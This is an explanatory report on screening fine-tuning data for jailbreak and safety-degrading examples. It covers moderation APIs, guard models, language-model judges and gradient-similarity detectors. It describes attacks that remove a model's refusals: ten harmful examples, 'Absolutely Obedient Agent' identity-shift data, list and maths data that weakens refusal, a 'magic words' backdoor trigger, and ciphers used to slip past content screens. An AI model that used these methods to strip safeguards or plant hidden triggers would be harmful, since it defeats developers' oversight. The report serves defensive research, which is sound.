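# Detecting and filtering jailbreak data in fine-tuning sets before training

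## How unsafe examples in fine-tuning data weaken a model

Detecting and filtering jailbreak data means searching a language model's fine-tuning data for examples that would make it answer harmful requests, and removing them before training. The word "jailbreak" first described prompts that get a chat model past its safety rules. A jailbreak through training data has a longer-lasting effect than a prompt because it changes the model itself.

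The training in question is fine-tuning. A company takes a finished chat model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and trains it briefly on its own material, perhaps a few thousand customer-service exchanges. That material is the fine-tuning set. Each item in it pairs a prompt with the response the model should learn to give, and often adds a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's message. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the wanted responses become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as

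$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where $s_i$, $u_i$ and $a_i$ are the system prompt, user message and response of example $i$, $\theta$ stands for the weights of the starting model, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that training makes to them. Nothing in the formula refers to safety. If a response in the data explains how to forge a prescription, training makes that response more probable like any other.

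The model being fine-tuned has normally been through safety training. Developers train it on demonstrations of good answers (instruction tuning) and then reward the kinds of answer that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Among other things, this teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers usually measure how reliably it refuses by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. Another language model usually judges the answers.

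### Ten examples

Later papers keep returning to a 2023 result from Qi and colleagues, though the models they tested are long out of date. They took ten harmful instructions with harmful responses from a collection that the AI company Anthropic had gathered in adversarial testing, and used them to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service for under $0.20. The model gave fully harmful answers to 1.8% of 330 test prompts before fine-tuning and 88.8% afterwards. None of the test prompts had appeared in the training data. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The ten-example run on Llama took only five updates to the weights.

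Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, points out that the tuned models answered requests for malware and bomb-making instructions although nobody had trained them on those tasks. The researchers infer that the models could already answer such requests, and that fine-tuning removed a guardrail without adding a new skill. This would explain how so little data can undo so much safety training.

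Whether a chat model refuses or complies may also depend largely on the first few words of its response. A response that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "1." usually continues as an answer. If that is right, fine-tuning only has to change those first words to make the model comply with harmful requests.

More recently, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted a simple classifier to the internal states of eight chat models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions. Using the internal states at the last word of the request, the classifier still worked almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The distinction between harmful and harmless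 was therefore still present inside these models, but they had stopped acting on it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) takes the similar view that fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognising harm and refusing. Both works studied fine-tuning on benign data, though Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that found much the same after training on openly harmful pairs.

### Four kinds of training pair

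Most of a typical fine-tuning set consists of ordinary pairs. A prompt asks how to descale a kettle, and the response recommends vinegar.

A fine-tuning prompt might ask how to get onto a neighbour's wi-fi without permission. If the response declines and suggests asking the neighbour, the pair is a safe demonstration. If the response gives a working method, the pair is an unsafe example, also called jailbreak data. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) sort their training data along these lines in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. Because both pairs share the same prompt, screening prompts alone would remove both or keep both.

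A filter that discards safe demonstrations along with harmful examples removes some of the data a developer should most want to keep. Safe demonstrations contain many alarming words because they pair harmful requests with safe responses. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 91.8%, but it was only 23.0% when they added 100 safe demonstrations to the set.

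The fourth kind of example looks harmless but weakens refusal. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) coined the name "safety-degrading data" for such pairs. This report uses the term more broadly, for any pair that weakens refusal after training, including openly unsafe ones. The harmless-looking pairs are the ones that make filtering difficult.

One variety is identity-shift data. For example, a prompt might ask for a short poem about rain, and the response declares itself a perfectly obedient assistant before supplying the poem. Qi and colleagues wrote ten such examples, giving the model a new identity as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". Neither OpenAI's moderation API (an online service that scores text for harmful content) nor their own GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Ten passes over the data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 87.3%.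 The researchers tested the fine-tuned model with the obedient-agent system prompt, but the original model had refused when given the same prompt.

The other kind of example is an ordinary request and answer, with no trick. For instance, the prompt might be a request for five things to take on a picnic, with a numbered list as the response, or a request to convert miles to kilometres, with the calculation as the response.

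### Benign data that weaken refusal

The evidence that lists and sums in fine-tuning data can make a model less safe comes mainly from He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. They started with Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers, and removed openly harmful examples. They then picked the 100 examples most similar to a handful of known unsafe ones, comparing either the model's internal states or the weight changes each example would cause. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised it to 13.0% on average, while fine-tuning on the 100 selected by internal states raised it to 71.0%. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%.

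Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions, so He and colleagues tested those formats directly. Fine-tuning on a hundred randomly chosen list examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 39.4%, and a hundred maths examples gave 56.3%. They also rewrote the responses in random pairs as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the front, while keeping the topics the same. This raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%, which fits their conjecture that refusal depends heavily on a response's opening words.

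Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, reached a similar result without using any known unsafe examples. They looked for outliers, meaning examples that call for unusually large changes to the weights. Over 90% of their first picks had extremely short answers. Training on these weakened refusal but also made the model reply in a word or two, so they adjusted their selection score to favour longer answers. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7B-Chat then scored 3.47 after training on 100 outliers from Alpaca and 3.71 after 100 from Dolly, another public instruction set. Random picks gave 1.13 and 1.21. Even when outliers made up just 1% of a set of about 2,000 Dolly examples, they made the model noticeably more harmful than random examples did.

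These numbers come mostly from Llama-2, and the results on newer models are mixed. The Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected using Llama-2 also raised Llama-3-8B-Chat's ASR to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects when they fine-tuned three later models on He and colleagues' top-100 Alpaca set. The models scored between 1.04 and 1.59 on one standard set of harmful prompts, using the same kind of 1-to-5 scale, while openly harmful data raised their scores above 4.5. The obedient-agent data had even less effect, with scores from 1.00 to 1.26. Fine-tuning may have larger effects when the examples are selected for the specific model being trained, or when more examples are used. Li and colleagues selected 1,000 Alpaca examples using Llama 3.1's own internal states, and training on them raised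 that model's ASR on one benchmark from 3.5% to 39%, compared with 18.5% for random examples. With 1,000 Dolly examples selected in the same way, the ASR reached 85%, compared with 51% for random ones.

The evidence that maths data makes models less safe is weaker. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models with LoRA, a light method that trains a small set of added weights. Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least ten percentage points in all 21 of its runs. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, did so in only one of the seven models, and medical exam questions in none. However, an earlier study by He and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 41% after training Llama-2 on 100 random GSM8K problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after GSM8K training, and one of the two models it tested, Llama-3.1-8B, had kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues'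 GSM8K runs. Differences in training settings may explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that they do.

Some of the reported damage may be measurement error. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety prompts with a single letter, and that an automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. In the paper's experiments, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe after training as before. Such errors are a good reason to distrust small increases in unsafe answers, but they are a poor explanation for the 71%, since He and colleagues had their judge mark down vague and repetitive answers.

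Wang and colleagues argue that harm comes from training a model to answer prompts it would otherwise have refused, whether or not the refusal was warranted, which would explain much of this. On their view, a harmless but suspicious-sounding question with a helpful answer pushes the model in the same direction as a harmful question with a harmful answer. They built matched sets of 100 harmless examples with identical answers and varied only the wording of the prompts. The original model refused 6% of the prompts in the mildest set and 88% in the most suspicious-sounding one. The harm score was 1.07 after training on the mildest set and 2.03 after training on the most suspicious-sounding one. The theory explains the effect of picnic lists less well, because no model refuses to write them.

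Someone building a filter can recognise an unsafe example by reading it, but they can't tell by reading whether a harmless-looking example will degrade safety, because that depends on the model that will be trained on it.

### Who does the screening

What a screener can do about all this depends on whose data it is and what they want.

The hardest case is a customer who means harm. When a provider sells fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains and hosts the model without handing over the weights. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a provider that can read every example but does not know in advance what share, if any, is harmful. The provider can train the model, test it, filter the data and train again, or reject the job. On its Azure service, Microsoft fails a job if the data contain harmful content above a set severity, and it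 evaluates the trained model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI has also tested trained models, across 13 safety categories according to its *Vision fine-tuning* guide. It is now closing its fine-tuning service and, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, no longer admits new users, so a newcomer could not repeat the twenty-cent attack there today.

A hostile customer adapts to the checks in place. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted through the training data. They added three "magic words" to 100 harmful prompts and mixed in 100 refusals of harmful prompts that lacked those words. The resulting model looked safe in an ordinary test, with an attack success rate of 4.2%, but the rate was 63.3% when the prompts included the magic words. Attackers can also write their examples in a cipher. Hu and colleagues do not cover either trick,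 because their method relies on a trustworthy safety test after training.

When a customer doesn't know there is a problem, the provider can see the same data and take the same measures as with a malicious customer, but nobody is trying to evade them. Qi and colleagues imagine a firm building a study helper for high-school students, which trusts the original model's safety and never checks whether it remains after fine-tuning. Such a customer will accept a warning or the addition of some safe demonstrations. But the data may contain nothing objectionable to find. One pass over ordinary Alpaca data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Filtering also removes examples that the customer collected for a reason.

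Another case is a developer cleaning its own large mixture of data, gathered from public datasets, user conversations or the output of other models. The developer has the weights and the data and can retrain as often as its budget allows, but it doesn't have time to read everything. In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, 97 unsafe examples were among roughly 41,800 pairs, or about one in 430. An automatic classifier cut the candidates to under 200, few enough for people to check by hand, and the confirmed cases then served as a pattern for finding the rest.

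Filtering differs from other defences because it acts on the data before the weights change. Other defences harden the model in advance, alter the training itself, for example by limiting how far the weights may move, or repair the weights afterwards. A developer can combine these defences, and a filter that misses some unsafe examples may still reduce how much the others have to counteract.

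## Screening by content with moderation APIs, guard models and language-model judges

The simplest filters estimate how harmful the text of each training example is. They can finish before training begins and don't need access to the weights of the model being trained. The three types are moderation APIs, guard models (language models fine-tuned to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe) and language-model judges (general models that score examples against a written rubric). Companies built moderation APIs and guard models mainly to monitor live conversations, which causes some of their faults as dataset filters.

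### Moderation APIs

A moderation API takes a string of text and returns a set of scores. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI ran at the time. OpenAI took a small GPT model and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with eight small networks that each score the text from 0 to 1 for one category of content. The categories were sexual content, sexual content involving minors, hate, hateful threats, violence, graphic violence, self-harm and harassment. Because each category has its own network, a text can score high on several at once, or on none.

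A filter needs one number per example, so somebody has to combine the scores. Pan and colleagues take the highest:

$$s(x) = \max_{c}\; p_c(x)$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the score of text $x$ for category $c$. A response that scores 0.02 for hate and 0.91 for violence gets 0.91. An average would make less sense, since a text can be thoroughly objectionable in one way and blameless in every other. The developer then sorts the dataset by $s$ and decides where to cut.

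The service also returns an overall true-or-false decision, `flagged`, and a true-or-false value for each category. Pan and colleagues used `flagged` where they needed a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI's guide does not state what score triggers a flag, but the cutoff is evidently not 0.5 in every case. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports an image flagged for violence at a score of 0.35.

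OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced the current version, omni-moderation-latest, which is based on GPT-4o. OpenAI calibrated its scores to reflect how likely the content is to match the category. According to the guide, however, OpenAI keeps upgrading the underlying model, so cutoffs based on the scores may need adjusting over time. A developer who filters the same dataset twice, a year apart, may therefore delete different examples.

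The current model covers 13 categories. Harassment and hate each have a second category for threats, sexual content has one for minors, and violence has one for graphic detail. Self-harm has two more, for stated intent and for instructions. The remaining two, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", matter most for jailbreak data. The illicit category covers advice or instructions on committing illicit acts, such as OpenAI's example, "how to shoplift". None of the eight categories of 2022 covered that, so the older model had little to detect in a calm guide to forging a prescription, which contains no hate, sex or violence.

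The API's categories have changed, so two older tests don't fairly estimate how the current model would do. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) ran the early 2024 version on four public sets of model responses, and its average F1 was only 23.2%. GPT-4, given a suitable prompt, reached 82.0% on the same sets. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the tool flags) as $2PR/(P+R)$. In the other test, Pan and colleagues describe an API with 11 categories; the newer model added two illicit categories, making 13.

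The 2022 model's scores also depended on very little text. Markov and colleagues deleted words from training examples one at a time until the score fell below 0.8. On average, they could cut an example from 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. But an earlier version had rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and text containing a "#" also got high hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

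If a few words can determine the score, a refusal that repeats the request could be flagged. OpenAI says its current service can flag refusals that discuss harmful content. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model, so its input includes instructions as well as the text to classify. Most comparisons of filters for fine-tuning data include the guard models Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

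Llama Guard 3 is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta fine-tuned to classify content. Its input contains a list of hazard categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The model's documentation page, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, defines 14 categories, including violent crimes, non-violent crimes, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories. A reply giving a working method for burglary would be labeled "unsafe" with the code S2, for non-violent crimes.

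The score comes from a step before any of this text appears. A language model produces its output in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it first computes a probability for every token it could write. Meta takes the probability of "unsafe" at the first position as the score:

$$s(u,a) = P_{\phi}(\text{“unsafe”} \mid \text{categories},\, u,\, a)$$

where $u$ is the prompt, $a$ the response and $\phi$ the weights of the guard. The developer picks a threshold and removes every example above it, or ranks the whole set by the score. Pan and colleagues rank examples this way with both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The probability is more useful to them than the written verdict because it distinguishes a borderline "unsafe" from a near-certain one.

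WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators, is a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. It labels each exchange in three ways: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Rao and colleagues explain the refusal label with the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). Giving the command and needlessly refusing are both harmless responses, so a harm label alone can't distinguish them.

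To train WildGuard, Rao and colleagues collected refusals and compliant answers to the same synthetic prompts by sending each prompt to a range of language models with an added instruction to refuse or to comply. They used GPT-4 to check the labels, then had people re-label a sample of 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92% of the labels for prompt harm and 95% of those for refusal, but only 82% of those for response harm.

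People also disagreed about whether responses were harmful. On WildGuard's test set, agreement among the three annotators was 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for response harm, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Response harm is the most important label for a data filter, but its correct answers are also the least settled. For clearly harmful prompts, a developer might do better to check whether the response refuses.

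### Harmful prompts with harmless answers

The earlier prompt about getting onto a neighbour's wi-fi without permission might be paired with a response that politely declines and suggests asking the neighbour. A screen applied only to the prompt would delete this pair because the prompt requests unauthorised access, while a screen applied to the response would keep it because the response is harmless. The table compares this pair with two others, assuming that both screens correctly label the text they assess.

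| Prompt | Response | Prompt-only screen | Response-aware screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to get onto a neighbour's wi-fi | Declines, suggests asking the neighbour | Deletes | Keeps |
| How to get onto a neighbour's wi-fi | Gives a working method | Deletes | Deletes |
| How toxic a pesticide is | Drifts into instructions for making it | Keeps | Deletes |

Discarding the pair in the first row is a loss because it is a safe demonstration. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, such pairs offset most of the damage from harmful examples, and a prompt-only screen would have discarded them all. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) uses the case in the third row to explain why screening prompts is not enough. The question is innocent, and the harm appears several paragraphs into the answer.

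The screener needs the prompt as context when it labels a response. "Sure, here is the recipe" may introduce a cake or a nerve agent, and Lenin and colleagues make a similar point. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard both accept the prompt and response together.

A developer using a moderation API can submit the prompt and response as one string or submit the response alone. Joining them makes a polite refusal more likely to be flagged because of alarming words in the prompt. Scoring the response alone reduces this risk but may miss an answer that is harmful only in light of the question. It still seems the better option when the data contain many safe demonstrations.

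A guard model may also receive the response and make little use of it. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of exchanges that share a prompt, where one answer is safe and the other is not. A guard they had trained on conventional data classified both answers correctly in 13.9% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. It did worse than chance because it tended to base its verdict on the prompt and so gave both answers the same one.

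They trace the fault to the training data. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the guard's training set, 97.8% were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well in training by relying on the start of the answer. They then trained it further on 106,043 new responses. About half of these were unsafe, and roughly half of the unsafe ones turned harmful only partway through. Averaging the weights of the old and new versions raised the guard's F1 from 72.8% to 83.6% and removed 38% of its false alarms.

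Lenin and colleagues consider this shortcut specific to guards that score a response word by word as a chatbot produces it. A dataset filter doesn't need to work that way, because the complete response is already available. Still, anyone who plans to filter with a guard can run the same test on it with only a few dozen harmful prompts, each paired with one refusal and one compliant answer.

### How accurate the guards are

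Meta reports an F1 of 93.9% for Llama Guard 3 on English responses, with false alarms on 4.0% of the safe ones. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a newer guard model, reports a much lower F1 of 65.1% for Llama Guard 3 across five public sets of responses, with a recall of 53.6%. WildGuard reached 77.9%, and Llama Guard 4, a larger successor to Llama Guard 3, reached 64.4%.

Most of this gap probably comes from different definitions of "unsafe". Meta tested Llama Guard 3 on an internal set labelled with the same hazard categories it was trained on, and acknowledges that a guard should do best on data whose policy matches its own. The scores in *RealGuard* vary accordingly, from 90.4% on one public set to 44.9% on another. Markov and colleagues met the same problem in 2022, when their classifier beat Perspective API on data labelled with OpenAI's categories but lost to it on comments labelled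 for toxicity. A developer can't tell from a benchmark how well a guard will do on a particular fine-tuning set, and has to label a sample by hand to find out.

Several guards from 2026 score in the low to middle eighties. HaloGuard 2.0, which has only 0.8 billion parameters, averages 83.6% over six English sets of responses, 2.6 points above the best version of Qwen3Guard that scores responses as they stream. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an overall F1 of 84.9% for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, on a mixture of prompts and responses, compared with 83.2% for NVIDIA's NemoGuard, 82.8% for Qwen3Guard and 84.8% for WildGuard, which dates from 2024. Guards have become smaller and cheaper to run since 2024, but they are hardly more accurate on these tests.

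For filtering, recall may matter more than F1, because ten missed harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's refusals. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 open guards on 79,331 samples, with recall as the main measure. The best guard, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, outperformed models three to five times its size but still missed 16.0% of the harmful samples.

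*Safety Reconstructed* also separates how well a model ranks unsafe texts above safe ones from how well its threshold is set, both of which affect F1. AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies, measures only the ranking. Qwen3Guard had the best average AUPRC in the comparison but a lower F1 than LLaDA-Guard on two sets of prompts, because its fixed threshold suited them badly. Someone who ranks a dataset and chooses their own cutoff can ignore the built-in threshold, so Qwen3Guard may be the better tool for them despite its lower F1.

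False alarms also add up when unsafe examples are rare. In Pan and colleagues' set of roughly 41,800 pairs, a false-alarm rate of 4% would have meant flagging about 1,670 safe examples. Llama Guard 3 narrowed that set to fewer than 200 candidates, so its false-alarm rate there was below 0.5%. Ordinary chat data seem to produce a much lower false-alarm rate than Meta's test set.

Language is another source of error. In Meta's own test, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of unsafe responses in English and 80.5% in the seven other languages it supports. A version of HaloGuard trained on 17 languages reached an F1 of 83.1% on a multilingual set, 5.0 points above the next best guard.

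### Guards that follow a written policy

Each guard model comes with its own definition of unsafe content, so a developer may prefer to supply one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open guard model that takes a developer-written policy and the content to be checked, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. For fine-tuning data, the policy could state a rule that a fixed list of hazards can't express as directly: a prompt-response pair is unsafe only if the response complies with a harmful request, and refusals are safe no matter how alarming the prompt is.

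OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports F1 scores for the smaller, 20-billion-parameter version of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. GPT-5 Thinking, an older general model not specially trained as a guard, scored 79.8% and 81.0%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run. This expense matters more when screening a million training examples than when checking a single conversation.

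It is less certain how faithfully such models follow an unfamiliar rule. Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) tests this by changing the policy so that the correct label for the same content also changes. Its guard model, trained on more than three million samples, many paired with altered rules, was right 74.2% of the time when it reasoned through the rules one by one. The general model used for comparison was right 64.7% of the time. A data filter that uses a custom policy will therefore probably mislabel a fair number of examples.

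### Language-model judges

A language-model judge can also apply a written policy, but it gives a grade instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used such a judge as a baseline for their own filter and published the whole rubric. The judge was Qwen 3 8B, a general chat model. It graded each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used public collection of fine-tuning data, from 0 (safest) to 5 (least safe).

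Under the rubric, a text with nothing inappropriate gets grade 0, and mild swearing or a casual mention of a stressful topic gets grade 1. Grade 2 covers content such as mild medical or legal advice without a disclaimer. Grade 3 covers brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crimes, grade 4 covers detailed references to illegal activities, and grade 5 covers instructions for illegal or harmful acts. The judge receives both the prompt and the response and assigns the highest grade that applies instead of adding up points. It returns the grade and a short reason in a fixed format, so a script can collect the grades and a person can check any that seem odd.

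Reddy and colleagues adapted this rubric from earlier work. It measures whether a text suits a general audience, not whether the text teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. A polite refusal that names a weapon could score a 3 for mentioning weaponry, while a harmless-looking pair that weakens refusal would score a 0. The rubric doesn't mention refusals, so a developer who wants to keep safe demonstrations would need to add a line about them.

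Results for two parts of Tulu 3 suggest that this matters in practice. The judge's filter removed only 20% of the dataset overall, but it removed 44.3% of the examples drawn from WildGuard's training data and 32.8% of those drawn from WildJailbreak, another collection of harmful and harmless requests. Both WildJailbreak examples that Reddy and colleagues print are refusals. If these are typical, much of what the judge removed from WildJailbreak was worth keeping.

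To filter the data, Reddy and colleagues sorted the examples by grade and removed the worst 20%, about 188,000 examples. Because there are only six possible grades, many examples tie, and the cutoff will almost always fall within a tied group. They broke ties at random.

The tie-breaking probably decided most of the removals. In seven parts of Tulu 3 that deal with mathematics, code, tables, science and similar material, the judge's filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples. Reddy and colleagues take the flat rate across the mathematics sets as a sign that a judge responds only to surface content. But a random draw would produce the same flat rate if nearly all of these examples had grade 0 and the cut fell within that group. In that case the share $x$ of the whole dataset with a higher grade follows from

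$$x + 0.155\,(1-x) = 0.20$$

which gives $x \approx 0.05$. On this estimate the judge objected to about 5% of Tulu 3, and chance picked the other three quarters of the deleted examples. A judge's grades can't fill a quota larger than the number of examples it objects to. A developer can avoid the problem by setting the cut at a grade instead of a percentage, or by using a score with finer steps, such as a guard model's probability.

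### What fine-tuning providers screen

Providers of fine-tuning services also screen the content of customers' training data. Microsoft's severity check on Azure is one example, and OpenAI has also rejected files before training. According to the error message users have quoted, OpenAI may reject a file because it "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or because it is an attempt to create model outputs that violate them.

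Users on OpenAI's developer forum report that files failed this check after passing the public moderation API. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a user ran every example through omni-moderation-latest, which flagged almost nothing, and still got the error. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user reports that no example scored as high as 0.001. OpenAI blocked that file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted it for GPT-3.5.

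A third thread, *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, has several such accounts. One user removed 17 flagged examples out of 900, but the file was still refused. Another got a file through by removing every example with any category marked true, whether or not the API had flagged the example as a whole. Someone else did the same and was left with 6% of the original data, but the file was refused again.

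These are users' own accounts of data that others can't inspect, and some of the files may have deserved rejection. A dataset that lost 94% of its examples to a moderation API almost certainly contained some sensitive material. But the users agree that the check on uploaded files differs from the public API, and the wording of the error message makes that likely. The phrase "too many examples" implies a count over the whole file, and the mention of an attempt to create forbidden outputs implies some assessment of what the file would teach a model. Scoring examples one at a time does neither. OpenAI's usage policies may also forbid things that the 13 moderation categories don't cover, and the contrast between GPT-3.5 and later models suggests that the check varied with the model.

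This arrangement is poor for honest customers because the message doesn't identify the offending examples, and users in these threads ask for that information. It does help the provider in one way, because an attacker can't use the public API to check in advance whether a file will pass.

### Content and effect

Moderation APIs, guard models and judges assess what a training example contains, not how training on it changes a model. Openly unsafe examples usually also make a model less safe, so a screener that catches them is useful and inexpensive. But He and colleagues found that training on lists and sums from Alpaca weakened refusal, even though the examples contained nothing objectionable. Reddy and colleagues give this as the reason that content filters struggle with safety-degrading data. Better guards or more careful rubrics would not help, because "safe" is the correct label for the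 content of these examples. People can also deliberately write harmful training data to pass content screens.

A content filter also gives an example the same score regardless of which model will train on it. The Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected did much less harm to the later models Wang and colleagues tested than to Llama-2, but a guard model would score them the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a filter needs information from the model being trained.

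## Screening by gradient similarity to known unsafe examples

Gradient-based detectors compare training examples by how they would change a model's weights. The developer collects a target set, a small group of examples already known to be unsafe, and computes the weight changes that training on them would cause. Any other training example that would cause similar changes is suspect, however harmless it looks. For example, a picnic list and a recipe for poison share hardly any words, but both may train the model to start with "1." and answer directly, and comparing gradients can detect this shared effect.

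### What one example's gradient is

Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a single example $z$, the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the wanted response, so the loss is smaller when that response is more probable. The fine-tuning formula given earlier sums this loss over the whole set.

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$, is a list of numbers, one for each weight. Each number measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. To lower the loss, training subtracts from each weight its number multiplied by the learning rate, $\eta$.

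A model with two weights can illustrate how a training step on one example affects the others. Suppose example A has the gradient (3, 4) and the learning rate is 0.01. One step on A changes the weights by −0.03 and −0.04. If example B has the gradient (4, 3), its loss changes by about 4 × (−0.03) + 3 × (−0.04) = −0.24, so B's response becomes more probable although the model never trained on B. For an example with the gradient (−4, 3), the effects of the two weight changes on the loss cancel, and for one with (−3, −4), the loss rises by about 0.25.

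The same calculation works for any number of weights. He and colleagues write it as

$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \;\approx\; \eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta),\, \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\big\rangle$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the weights after one step on $z$, and the angle brackets mean the dot product: multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. If $z'$ is a guide to forging prescriptions and the dot product is positive, then training on $z$ makes the model slightly more likely to write that guide. If it is negative, training on $z$ makes the guide less likely. The formula treats the loss as a straight line near the current weights, so it holds only for small steps.

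### From influence functions to a cosine

Estimating how much each training example contributes to a given model behaviour is known as data attribution. The most direct way is to delete the example, retrain and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for every example in a large set. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result of a deletion without retraining. Apart from scaling, the estimate is

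$$\nabla\ell(z';\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

The extra term $H$, the Hessian, is a table of how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. It corrects for the curvature that the straight-line formula ignores. For a model with 8 billion weights, the table would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers can only approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found these approximations fragile and inaccurate in large networks.

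Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the Hessian by following the training run itself. Their method, TracIn, adds up how much the loss on a test case changes each time training uses the example in question. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, the exact version assumes that the model trains on one example at a time, which would be far too slow in practice. The practical version saves the model at a few checkpoints $c$ during training and adds up the dot products there:

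$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{c}\eta_c\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta_c),\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta_c)\big\rangle$$

This repeats the one-step formula at several points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

*LESS* (2024) adapted this approach to language model fine-tuning. Given a few examples of a task, it picks the training data that should help most with it. Models trained on the 5% it selected often did better than models trained on all the data, and they beat models trained on a random 5% by 2 to 5 points. Simpler selection methods tended to pick data on the same topic as the task, while LESS was better at finding data that needed the same kind of reasoning. A safety filter needs a similar ability, because safety-degrading examples may have nothing to do with harmful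 topics. A developer can turn LESS into a filter by replacing the task examples with unsafe ones and deleting the training data that best matches them.

LESS also replaces the dot product with the cosine, which ignores the size of the two gradients and compares only their directions. With $g(z)$ for the gradient of a training example and $\bar g_T$ for the average gradient of the target set $T$, the influence score is

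$$s(z)=\cos\big(g(z),\bar g_T\big)=\frac{\langle g(z),\bar g_T\rangle}{\lVert g(z)\rVert\,\lVert \bar g_T\rVert}$$

The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Examples A and B above have a cosine of 0.96. If a developer uses several checkpoints, they add up the cosines from each, weighted by learning rate.

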